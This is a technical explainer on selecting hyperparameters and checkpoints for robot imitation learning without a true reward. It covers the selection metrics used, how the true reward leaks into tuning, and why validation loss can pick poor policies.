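# Choosing Hyperparameters for Imitation Learning Without the True Reward

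## Imitation learning and the choices a missing reward leaves open

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recorded examples of a task done well. Researchers use it mostly for control, such as making a simulated robot walk, a robot hand open a door, or a real arm pick up a ball. Reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function, a formula that scores each step of behavior, and searches by trial and error for behavior with a high total score. For many tasks, nobody has a usable formula. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the reward may be unknown, difficult to specify or too sparse to be practical, while demonstrating the behavior is easier.

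A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the angles and velocities of a robot's joints. An action is the command sent to the motors. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions, and today it is nearly always a neural network. A rollout is one episode in which the policy acts, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The true reward is the reward function that defines the task, and the true return is its sum over an episode (some papers give later rewards less weight). Demonstrations are recorded episodes from an expert, who may be a person at the controls or, in most simulated studies, another program. Each demonstration lists the states the expert passed through and usually the action it took in each. The learner gets the demonstrations but no reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*,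 Ho and Ermon (2016) also rule out any other reinforcement signal and do not let the learner ask the expert for more data during training.

### How the algorithms learn

Behavioral cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The training program computes the network's action at each demonstrated state and adjusts the network's weights θ to bring that action closer to the expert's:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\,L(a^*, \pi_\theta(s))\,\big]$$

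Here s is a state, a* the expert's action, π the policy and L a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The method needs no access to the robot or simulator during training, and its training target is fixed. Its weakness is that it trains only on states the expert visited. In a rollout, a small error leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next error is likely to be larger, so errors compound over the episode. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, warn that a cloned policy can fail catastrophically once it strays from the states the expert covered. Robot builders still use the approach. The four policies that Cowling (2026) trained for a low-cost arm in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* all learn by fitting demonstrated actions.

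Adversarial imitation lets the policy practice. Ho and Ermon borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. In the imitation version the second network, the discriminator D, takes a state and an action and outputs the probability that the pair came from the expert. Training alternates between two updates. The program runs the policy, collects the pairs it produces and trains D to separate them from the demonstrated pairs; then it improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as D mistakes the policy's pairs for the expert's. Written as one problem:

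$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

With an ideal discriminator, this reduces a statistical distance (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) between the expert's distribution of state-action pairs and the policy's. When the two distributions match, the optimal D outputs 0.5 everywhere. The formula above follows Arulkumaran and Lillrank, for whom a high D means expert-like. Ho and Ermon's D is the probability that a pair did *not* come from the expert, so copying a reward formula between papers requires checking the convention. Several formulas turn D into a reward, and which one to use is itself a setting. Training the policy also took Ho and Ermon about as many interactions with the simulator as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

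Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning, or PWIL, keeps the trial and error and drops the discriminator. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, build the reward from a transport distance, which they explain with piles of dirt and holes. Each state-action pair the policy visits is a pile, each demonstrated pair is a hole, and the Wasserstein distance is the least total carrying needed to put all the dirt into the holes. Finding the cheapest plan requires the whole episode. PWIL has to hand out a reward at every step, so it moves each pile as soon as it appears, into the nearest holes that still have room. Take an episode of two steps and four demonstrated pairs. Each pile holds 1/2 and each hole takes 1/4, so the first step fills the two closest holes and the second must travel to the remaining two, however far away they are. A policy therefore gains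 little by hovering around one demonstrated state. The greedy plan can never cost less than the best one (in the paper's small illustration it costs 7 against 5), which makes it an upper bound on the distance, and training pushes that bound down. A step with carrying cost c earns

$$r = \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta T}{\sqrt{|S|+|A|}}\; c\right)$$

where T is the length of the episode and |S| + |A| counts the dimensions of state and action. The demonstrations fix this rule before training starts. A person still has to set α and β, and also to decide how to measure the distance between two states. When Dadashi and colleagues stopped rescaling each coordinate by its spread in the demonstrations, performance dropped markedly in every environment but one.

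### What someone has to choose

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, such as a learning rate, the size of a network or the form of the reward. A configuration is one complete assignment of values, and a sweep is a set of training runs with different configurations, from which somebody will pick one. Behavioral cloning has the fewest settings. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, varied its learning rate, the depth and width of the network, two kinds of regularization and the scaling of the inputs. For PWIL, they varied α, β and the number of expert transitions placed in the learner's memory at the start, as well as all the settings of the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. Adversarial imitation adds a second network, the discriminator, which has its own settings. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021),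 in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, counted more than 50 design choices for these methods and trained over 500,000 agents to compare them. Some of these choices interact. For example, the best regularizer for the discriminator depends strongly on the discriminator's learning rate, so tuning one while holding the other fixed can mislead.

A poor configuration can make an imitation method fail completely. Dadashi and colleagues tried 729 configurations of an existing adversarial method on Humanoid, a simulated body with many joints, and seven reached an average return above 1,000. A return of about 5,000 corresponds to standing, and their own method got the body to run, with a return above 7,000.

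Even after the configuration is chosen, someone must still choose which trained policy to put on the robot. Training programs save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and the last may not be the best. Orsini and colleagues saw policies that began from behavioral cloning get worse soon after adversarial training started, because the discriminator and value network were still random. The policy also depends on the random seed, which sets things like the initial weights and the order of the data. Cowling trained SmolVLA, a pretrained vision-and-language policy, four times on the same 200 demonstrations with the same settings but different seeds. In ten rollouts each, the four policies moved the arm from its rest pose 2, 3, 6 and 10 times, although their prediction errors on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1%. Ten rollouts is a small sample, but across all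 the training-set sizes the seeds differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.04).

Practitioners must also choose an algorithm, and no single ranking holds across tasks. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave seven algorithms the same tuning budget on four simulated robots. Behavioral cloning had the highest mean return on Ant and HalfCheetah but the lowest on Walker2D, where it scored 220 against 645 for the best method. Results often varied widely across the five seeds, so the order of the middle-ranked algorithms means little, but behavioral cloning's change from first to last is harder to dismiss as noise.

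These choices multiply, so a modest sweep of 25 configurations, with three seeds per configuration and ten checkpoints per seed, produces 750 policies per algorithm. Evaluating each policy with ten rollouts requires 7,500 rollouts. Cowling points out that each rollout on a real robot requires minutes of attention and a reset by hand.

### The contradiction

In reinforcement learning, a simple way to choose hyperparameters is to run the candidates and keep the one that collects the most reward. Hussenot and colleagues observe that researchers commonly do the same in imitation learning, although the problem starts from the absence of a reward. This method requires the true reward, and if that were available, one could train the policy on it directly. Demonstrations might still help, but using them alongside a reward is a different problem, reinforcement learning with demonstrations, which has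 its own methods.

It is easy to see why researchers use the true reward to tune hyperparameters. Simulated benchmarks come with a reward function, and researchers often need it to produce an expert. Ho and Ermon produced theirs by running reinforcement learning on the true cost functions (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), then gave the imitation learner only the resulting trajectories. The function is still in the code, so using it to score a hyperparameter sweep takes one line.

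The argument against choosing hyperparameters with the true reward is strongest when that reward would have scored every step. It is weaker when a person can watch an episode and say whether the task was done, because these judgments may be far too few to train on but enough to compare a handful of policies. Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge this case but set it aside. They address tasks where no success signal exists, where one is too expensive, or where a careless signal or a biased judge would skew which policy is selected. The argument applies fully to someone with 750 candidates, but it may not apply to someone choosing among the last five.

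### Judging a substitute

Without the true return, researchers need a proxy criterion, a score that stands in for it. They test such criteria in simulation by training many policies, scoring each one by the criterion, and then checking the scores against the true returns. Hussenot and colleagues did this with more than 10,000 agents. A criterion can be far off about the size of the return and still be useful, because selection requires only a good ordering of the candidates, or merely a good first pick. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) make this point about learning from logged data, where the same difficulty arises, in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and they measure the quality of the ordering and of the first pick separately.

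Rank correlation, or Spearman's rho, measures the ordering. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks in place of values. For n policies without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's rank by the criterion and its rank by true return. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders −1. Many criteria are errors or distances, for which low is good, so a useful one may appear in a paper with a rho near −1; Cowling reports his correlations that way.

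Selection regret is the true return of the best candidate minus the true return of the candidate that the criterion ranks first. Paine and colleagues define a more general version, regret@k, for people who can try the top k candidates and keep the best of them.

The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose a sweep yields five policies and a criterion gets the order right except that it swaps the top two:

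| Policy | True return | True rank | Rank by the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 90 | 1 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which most readers would call excellent. But the selected policy is D, and the regret is 90 − 40 = 50, more than half of the 90 available. If the criterion had swapped A and B instead, rho would still be 0.9, but the regret would be zero. With the original ranking, trying the top two candidates would also have reduced the regret to zero.

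Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, use ten policies to show a larger disagreement between Spearman's rho and the quality of the top-ranked policy. A ranking that reverses the best five policies and orders the rest correctly has a rho of 0.76, even though it puts the fifth-best policy first. A ranking that orders the best two correctly and reverses the other eight has a rho of −0.02, even though it puts the best policy first. Rho weights a mistake among the worst policies as heavily as the same mistake among the best, and it ignores how far apart the returns are.

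Hussenot and colleagues add a measure that covers only how well a criterion separates good policies from poor ones. They count a policy as good if its true return is above 75% of the expert's performance. The ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the criterion ranks a randomly drawn good policy above a randomly drawn poor one; random guessing gives 0.5. Its value depends on the threshold for a good policy. If the expert in the example scores 100, only E is good, the criterion ranks it above three of the four poor policies, and the ROC-AUC is 0.75. If the expert scores 50, D and E are both good and the ROC-AUC is a perfect 1, but the regret is still 50.

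Regret is the closest of these measures to what matters for someone who must put one policy on a robot, but it only compares candidates with one another. If the Humanoid sweep had consisted only of the 722 configurations that never scored above 1,000, a criterion with zero regret would still have selected a policy that could not make the humanoid stand up.

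## Which information the selection may use, and where the true reward gets in

Before choosing a criterion, a practitioner has to decide what information the selection may use. Hussenot and colleagues argue that selection should strictly match the conditions in which the algorithm will be used. A practitioner who must learn from a fixed dataset should also tune on that dataset, without running the robot, while one who may run the robot but will never see a reward should tune with rollouts and no reward. Real projects vary more than these two cases, so it helps to distinguish five levels of access to information.

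| Level | What the selection may use | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Demonstrations only | Recorded states and actions, some of them kept out of training | A set of logs, no simulator, and a robot too costly or dangerous to run with untested policies |
| 2. Unscored rollouts | Demonstrations, plus episodes in which the candidates act and nobody scores them | A simulator or a sturdy robot, and a task with no usable measure of success |
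| 3. Judged rollouts | Demonstrations, plus a small number of episodes that a person or sensor marks as success or failure | A robot laboratory, and a task whose outcome anyone can see |
| 4. Reward on other tasks | The true return on tasks that resemble the new one | A team with simulated benchmarks and a new task that has no reward |
| 5. Reward on this task | The true return or true success rate of every candidate | A simulated benchmark |

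Behavioral cloning trains on demonstrations alone, so selecting at level 1 doesn't require running the robot. It does leave less training data, because demonstrations set aside for scoring can't be used for training. Hussenot and colleagues set aside only five per task for this reason. Adversarial imitation and PWIL already need rollouts for training, so their users can move to level 2 with little extra effort. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) define a problem in which the learner gets expert trajectories and may interact with the environment, but sees no reward in either.

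Level 3 differs from level 5 mostly in the number of judgments. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) present a method that plans corrections to a cloned policy's actions, and they measure its success rate over 50 simulated rollouts. They recommend tuning three of its training settings and list five, four and three values for them, which makes 60 combinations. Scoring each combination with 50 rollouts would take 3,000 rollouts for one task and one random seed. At two minutes each on a real robot, someone would have to watch for 100 hours. A simulated study that scores every candidate by its success rate therefore belongs at level 5, even though a person could give the same yes-or-no verdict on each rollout. Researchers who say they used judged rollouts should report how many.

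Level 4 does not include level 3, because a team can have rewards for a dozen simulated tasks and no way of judging the new one. In the version that Hussenot and colleagues tested, the tuner rescales returns on each of the other tasks so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, then picks the configuration with the highest average. They expected success to depend heavily on how similar the tasks are. Arulkumaran and Lillrank's results give some reason for caution, since a few of their tuned settings stayed the same across all four of their robots but they saw no general trend.

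Choosing at level 5 is called oracle selection. It is a sensible way to find out how well a method could do with ideal tuning, but it misleads when a paper presents the result as what the method achieves without a reward.

### Configurations and checkpoints

Leakage occurs when the true reward influences a result that a paper presents as obtained without it. Researchers can use the true reward to choose a configuration or checkpoint, narrow the search ranges, select demonstrations, or decide what form the learned reward takes. They can also inherit defaults that were shaped by the true reward, or use a rule that ends an episode when the robot fails, which lets the true reward in. Measuring a policy's true return after the choice is final, to check how good the choice was, is not leakage.

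The true reward gets in most directly through the choice of configuration. Arulkumaran and Lillrank write in their results section that they evaluated the algorithms, but did not train them, against the true reward. This is accurate, but it doesn't tell the reader that they also used the true return to choose the settings, which they disclose in the caption of the hyperparameter table in their appendix. They gave each algorithm a budget of 20 evaluations of Bayesian optimization, a search that uses the results so far to decide which configuration to try next. The score was the average return over the last five evaluations of a run.

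The equal budget makes the comparison fairer for people who can measure the return. It doesn't establish which algorithm someone without a reward should use, because an algorithm that needs careful tuning loses more when the tuner can't see the return. Twenty tries also search less thoroughly for methods that have many more settings than others.

The same problem arises when choosing a checkpoint within a single run. Suppose four checkpoints have true returns of 20, 90, 40 and 50. The run scores 90 if we report its best checkpoint, but 50 if we report its last checkpoint or the average of all four. Someone without the true reward has no obvious reason to stop at the second checkpoint. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) calls choosing a checkpoint under these conditions "blind model selection" and tabulates how much performance is lost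 by selecting with different substitute scores. The proposed method constructs its own reward, which trains the policy effectively, but according to the appendix, this reward may be a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep.

A researcher can keep the true reward out of checkpoint selection by fixing a rule in advance, such as taking the last checkpoint or averaging over several. The researcher must choose the rule before seeing the returns, because choosing between rules by comparing their returns also uses the true reward.

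### Pruned ranges and inherited defaults

A large 2021 tuning study by Orsini and colleagues shows how information from the true return can pass from one paper to the next. Their first experiment trained more than 120,000 agents, varying 57 hyperparameters. Each value was drawn at random from a list, and they had checked by hand that the lists included the best values. They then removed the options that had clearly done badly and trained more than 250,000 further agents, varying 43 hyperparameters. Most of their conclusions come from this second experiment. Smaller experiments brought the total to more than 500,000 agents.

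Every configuration was scored by true return. Each agent was evaluated ten times over its training, for 50 episodes each time, and its score was the average of the ten evaluations, which favors configurations that learn quickly. At 500 episodes per agent, the second experiment alone used more than 125 million episodes scored by true return.

Pruning makes sense in a study of which design choices matter, because it keeps hopeless configurations from obscuring the differences among good ones. But anyone without the true reward needs to interpret the results carefully. To compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, for example, Orsini and colleagues looked at all the random configurations that used each one and reported the 95th percentile of performance. They interpret this as roughly what a person could expect after trying 13 random configurations. The chance that all 13 fall below the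 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or about 51%, so there is a roughly even chance that at least one reaches it. Identifying that configuration is trivial with the true return, but without it the tuner doesn't know which of the 13 policies is the good one.

Pruning the ranges also makes any selection criterion applied afterward look better. Once someone has used returns to remove the bad values, even a random pick from the rest may do reasonably well. Testing a criterion only on such a range doesn't show how it would do on a sweep like the one Dadashi and colleagues ran on Humanoid, in which nearly every configuration failed.

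Most researchers never run such a study. They copy settings from a paper that did, or from the code of an earlier method, as Arulkumaran and Lillrank did for most settings of their reinforcement learning algorithm. A copied setting is a legitimate level 4 choice if its author tuned it using returns on other tasks, but it is indirectly a level 5 choice if the author used returns on the task that the new paper reports. The second case is easy to fall into because imitation papers keep using the same few simulated robots, such as Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid.

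A default can also be wrong for a particular set of demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues compared demonstrations from human operators and trained programs on two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. The reward log D − log(1−D), where a high D again means expert-like, worked best for machine demonstrations, and −log(1−D) worked best for human ones. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with machine demonstrations but hurt with human ones. Human demonstrations also needed more regularization and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates.

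One suspected reason is that people pause to think, so the most common action in a state may be to do nothing. Another is that the operators could declare the task finished whenever they liked, while the policy had to act for exactly 200 steps and so could not reproduce their timing. The reward −log(1−D) corresponds to a distance with an upper limit, which Orsini and colleagues suspect makes it more forgiving when an exact match is impossible. Two tasks are too few to establish the best settings for human data in general, but they are enough to doubt that a default tuned on machine demonstrations will suit demonstrations recorded by a person.

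The door task's built-in reward is highest when the door is fully open, but the operators sometimes stopped a little earlier. Oracle selection would therefore favor a policy that opens the door wider than the operators did, even though the policy is supposed to imitate them. Orsini and colleagues still consider the reward a reasonable measure overall.

### Demonstrations and the form of the reward

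The true reward can also get in through the choice of demonstrations, which people often make by looking at the return. Arulkumaran and Lillrank took the highest-performing dataset available for each robot. Orsini and colleagues could not easily replay the human hammering demonstrations in their dataset, but suspected from the low returns that some had failed. Without a reward, a practitioner could usually still catch a failed demonstration by watching it being recorded, but would find it harder to rank two successful ones by quality.

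*DataMIL* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration in a large mixed pool helps a target task, then trains on the most helpful ones. One version bases the estimate on the success of actual rollouts, and the other uses a proxy. The paper compares them on four tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. Each version kept the top 10% of a pool of expert and poorer demonstrations. The proxy version performed only slightly worse than the rollout version on every task, and both produced better policies than training on the whole pool or only on the few demonstrations of the target task. So leakage of the true reward through the choice of data could change a result considerably, but on these four tasks the true success rate was not needed to choose the data well.

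The form of the learned reward is a more technical choice that readers easily mistake for part of the algorithm. Random Expert Distillation, or RED, trains one network on expert data to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. An accurate prediction suggests that the state-action pair resembles the expert's, so the reward is high. A temperature controls how the reward responds to the prediction error, and it is hard to regard as a neutral default. *Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2026) points out that RED's original authors set it by hand to a different value for every environment, from 250 to 250,000.

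Two later teams replaced the hand-set values with rules that don't need the true reward. Blondé and colleagues rescale the learned rewards in each training batch by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles. Arulkumaran and Lillrank set the equivalent parameter from the median distance between points in the expert data, because they found no clear way to apply the original authors' rule. A setting computed from the demonstrations doesn't have to be selected, which removes one opportunity for leakage.

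The same study by Arulkumaran and Lillrank also has an example of the opposite. Generative moment matching imitation learning, the best overall of their seven algorithms, rewards a state-action pair for resembling the expert's pairs and penalizes it for resembling the policy's own. They made the penalty optional and included that choice in the search, which ended up dropping the penalty in half of the environments. The true return therefore helped determine what the policy was trained to do.

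### Episodes that end on failure

Information about the true reward gets in least visibly through the simulator's rules for ending an episode. Many benchmarks stop an episode early when the robot falls over or drops the object it is holding. Whoever wrote that rule knew what the task was, and the learner gets some of that knowledge through the early stops, even though it never sees a reward.

If a discriminator has learned nothing and outputs D = 0.5 for every pair, the reward −log(1−D) is 0.69 at every step. A policy that stays upright for 1,000 steps collects 693, and one that falls after 50 steps collects 35. Reinforcement learning will therefore teach the robot to stay up, with no help from the demonstrations. The reward log D is −0.69 per step, so it favors falling early, which totals −35, over staying up, which totals −693. The form log D − log(1−D) is zero at D = 0.5 and favors neither,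 but it turns negative whenever the discriminator can tell that a pair came from the policy, as it usually can early in training.

Orsini and colleagues saw this pattern in their results. In five of their ten tasks (Hopper, Walker2D, Ant, Humanoid, and one in which a hand must turn a pen), episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behavior. On these tasks, −log(1−D) often did best and log D worst. They then compared runs with and without an absorbing state, a technique from the earlier Discriminator-Actor-Critic method. This technique treats a finished episode as entering a special state that it never leaves, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. The sum of rewards therefore no longer stops when the policy falls over. Without the absorbing state, −log(1−D) did much better than the other rewards, but this advantage disappeared when the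 absorbing state was used. They conclude that without it, the bias in the reward, rather than actual imitation of the expert, largely drives the learning.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank knew of this bias, and note that even a constant reward can beat the learned ones in some environments. In response, they used log D − log(1−D) as the reward for two of their adversarial methods, but they left out the absorbing state because they thought it mattered mainly for tasks such as reaching a target. Orsini and colleagues, using a different physics simulator, found the absorbing state crucial for Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, three of the four robots in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison. Leaving it out may have caused some of the weak results for adversarial methods in that comparison.

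If a person or sensor stops a real robot when it falls, the learner receives a failure signal on every training rollout, which is far more information than the handful of judgments at level 3. If nothing ends the episode, a method that looked good on Hopper may have lost the signal that made it work. On a simulated task, training once with a constant reward is an easy way to check for this dependence. If the robot still learns to walk, the end-of-episode rule explains most of the method's success. The selection criterion needs the same scrutiny, because any score that adds a positive amount per step will favor long episodes whether or not they resemble the demonstrations.

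### What three recent papers disclose

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate what a reader can learn from current appendices, but they are far too few to show how common any practice is.

Blondé and colleagues write that they did no per-task tuning for any method. Their own method resembles RED, except that it also trains the predicting network to be wrong on the policy's state-action pairs. It needs a loss function to measure how far the two networks' outputs differ. They say they preferred losses without hyperparameters unless a task required more, and on most tasks they used simple losses with little or nothing to tune. None of these performed satisfactorily on Humanoid, so for that task alone they used a histogram loss with four settings of its own. They report that this loss also works on easier tasks if someone adapts its settings to each. Switching losses for Humanoid amounts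 to choosing the form of the reward per task, and somebody had to see results on Humanoid to know that the switch was needed. They do not describe how they decided, but watching a few rollouts might have been enough to notice that the humanoid was not walking, which would make this a level 3 choice.

One competing method had no Humanoid settings published by its authors, so Blondé and colleagues began their search from the settings for Ant. In their experimental section and implementation appendix, they don't say which score guided this search or give a rule for choosing checkpoints.

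Poole and Lee (2026) are more forthcoming in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, which adds to an existing imitation algorithm a term based on "good" and "bad" labels for individual steps of a demonstration. They state that they took hyperparameters from other authors' recommendations or from limited searches, and they list the values. They searched their own method's settings on one of the navigation tasks that appear in the results. For a competing method that learns from preferences, they ran a grid of 120 combinations and chose by performance on three tasks, all of which also appear in the results. On the simulated walker alone, they doubled the weight of their own term and added positive labels to every expert step, because this worked better. The appendix is specific enough for a reader to identify these as level 5 choices. They avoided the same problem with checkpoints by evaluating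 every 10,000 training steps and reporting the mean of the last ten evaluations over five seeds, rather than a lucky peak.

The true measure also enters their study through the training labels. Poole and Lee score misalignment by the share of steps on which a policy incurs a cost, for example by exceeding a speed limit, and write that they use this cost exclusively for evaluation. On the three locomotion tasks, however, a program generated the "bad" labels from those same violations. They disclose this and give their reasons, including testing synthetic feedback for cases where human feedback is hard to get. But because the policy on those tasks trains on a signal derived from the measure that later scores it, the large drops in misalignment there are weaker evidence about human feedback than the drops on the navigation tasks, where a person gave the labels.

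Jain and colleagues report the most settings but explain the least about how they chose them. In their main reinforcement learning baseline, they tuned the reward model's number of update epochs and batch size and kept the best version, with values of 2 and 100, but they do not say how they measured which was best. Their appendices on implementation and baselines give no rule for choosing the checkpoint they evaluated. The number of top candidate plans the planner keeps is 64 in the text and 32 in the table. For SAILOR itself, they list the ranges to search but no score for comparing settings, so anyone who applies the method to a task without a success signal has to find a score.

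## Action error on held-out demonstrations

Action error takes the least work to compute of any selection score, and it requires no rollouts. A practitioner keeps some demonstrations out of training, gives each candidate policy the states recorded in them, and measures how far its actions are from the demonstrator's. This score is available at level 1, where the practitioner has only demonstrations. Most robot papers report a similar score, the validation loss, which is the training objective computed on the held-out demonstrations. The two scores are identical for some policies, but for others the validation loss includes quantities that never affect what the robot does. Some of the worst selections described below come from treating the validation loss as an action error.

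### Computing the error

Many current policies predict a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a widely used example, predicts 100 successive actions from one observation. Let a be the demonstrator's command to joint j, h steps after frame n, and â the policy's prediction of it. For N frames, H steps and J joints, the mean absolute error and mean squared error are

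$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n,h,j} |\hat a_{n,h,j} - a_{n,h,j}| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n,h,j} (\hat a_{n,h,j} - a_{n,h,j})^2$$

A policy that outputs probabilities can also receive a negative log-likelihood, which is low when the policy gave the demonstrated chunk a high probability:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log \pi(a_{n,1:H} \mid s_n)$$

MSE, MAE and NLL can rank policies differently when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. Suppose half of them pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A policy that drives straight into it (0) has an MSE of 1. A policy that picks a side at random matches the demonstration half the time and misses by 2 otherwise, so its MSE is 2. MSE therefore ranks the policy that crashes higher, MAE is 1 for both, and NLL is lower for a policy that puts its probability on the two sides. It is unclear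 how often this matters. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) score the average of a policy's sampled actions, which hides any such split, but they found little sign of one in the policies they trained.

Action coordinates need rescaling before their errors are added together. If the gripper command runs from 0 to 1 and a joint angle from −180 to 180 degrees, an error of one degree counts as much as confusing an open gripper with a closed one. Dividing each coordinate by its spread in the demonstrations fixes this, as long as the divisors are the same for every candidate.

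Training and held-out data should be split by whole episodes. At 30 frames per second, neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Cowling held out 25 complete episodes, spread over all nine recording batches, and computed uncertainty across episodes rather than frames. Scoring only every fifth frame changed the action error by 0.2 to 0.3%, so the error can be calculated with less compute.

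A reported error also needs its horizon, the number of future steps it covers, because the same network can look better or worse depending on which steps are counted. Cowling counts the steps each policy executes before it plans again, which is 100 for ACT but 24 for another policy in the same study. Errors generally grow with distance into the future, but on 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, Lazzati and colleagues found that their policy predicted the action ten steps ahead more accurately than the immediate one, apparently because people react to what they saw a moment earlier. Lazzati and colleagues use the error only to analyze how well a policy fits the data, and state that they do not treat it as a stand-in for task success.

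### Why a low error can hide a bad policy

Held-out demonstrations contain only states that the demonstrator reached. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states that a good fit on them guarantees a match only near the expert's trajectories. A policy with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step completes a 100-step episode without a mistake only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. In the other 63% of episodes, it reaches a state where the held-out demonstrations don't measure its error.

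How much this costs depends on what happens after the mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the classical worst case. Let each step of the task have a cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost over T steps, and let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

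$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation of the bound for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. The policy makes its first mistake at any given step with probability at most ε. In the worst case, it never recovers and loses the maximum of 1 at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and lead to a loss of at most T, so the expected loss is at most εT². With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, a policy that never recovers loses about 4.9 per episode on average, and the bound is 10. With 200 steps, the loss is about 18.8 and the bound is 40, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss.

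The bound is tight, since some problems do produce quadratic growth, but the extra cost grows more slowly in many robot tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that this cost is at most uTε if ε measures the policy's mistakes in the states that the policy itself visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterward, and it stays small when the expert can recover within a few steps. But measuring that ε requires asking the expert what to do in each new state, which is impossible with only a fixed set of demonstrations.

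Neither bound provides a way to rank candidates. Both count an action as right or wrong, but a robot's continuous commands almost never match the demonstrator's exactly. Both also treat all mistakes alike, although a one-centimeter error matters more while gripping an object than while approaching it. Critical Interval MSE and RACE are newer criteria designed to correct this second problem.

Later theory gives more favorable results for long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that cloning can reach a guarantee that does not worsen with T if the expert is deterministic and within the class of policies being searched. Training on log-likelihood preserves this guarantee even if the optimizer stops slightly short of the best fit, whereas minimizing the number of mismatches may not. This is a reason to train on log-likelihood, but it does not imply that, of two trained policies,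 the one with the lower held-out NLL will succeed more often.

### When the lowest validation loss picks the wrong checkpoint

The best-known evidence against selecting by validation loss comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the robomimic benchmark. Mandlekar and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of recent states, to imitate human demonstrations, and tested each saved checkpoint in 50 simulated rollouts. On Square, where the arm must place a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7% of the time and the one with the lowest validation loss 2.7%. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the success rates were 64.0% and 0.7%. These are averages over three seeds, from runs that held out 30% of the data, so a shortage of validation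 data is unlikely to explain the gap.

The best figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of about 40 noisy measurements per run, but that cannot explain a gap of 78 points. The validation loss reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300 of 2,000, and success kept climbing while the loss rose. Across the datasets compared, choosing either the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the last checkpoint gave policies 10 to 100% worse than the best, in relative terms.

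Part of the mismatch may come from the loss. These policies output a mixture of bell curves over actions, and the NLL depends on both the centers and widths of the curves. If a prediction misses by 0.05 and training narrows the curve's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 without moving its center, the NLL for that action rises by about 10. During rollouts, however, Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the learned widths with a tiny fixed value. Curves that grew too narrow would therefore have raised the validation loss without changing what the robot did.

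ACT has a similar problem. During training, an encoder network compresses each demonstrated chunk into a short code meant to capture the demonstrator's style, and the loss includes a penalty, with a weight of 10, for the information in this code. In rollouts, ACT drops the encoder and sets the code to zero. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, trained ACT with and without the encoder on a simulated task in which one arm hands a cube to the other. Only the version with the encoder had the penalty in its validation loss. That version led by 4.4 percentage points when both used their final checkpoints, after 100,000 training steps, but trailed by 4.1 when both used the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss from the same runs.

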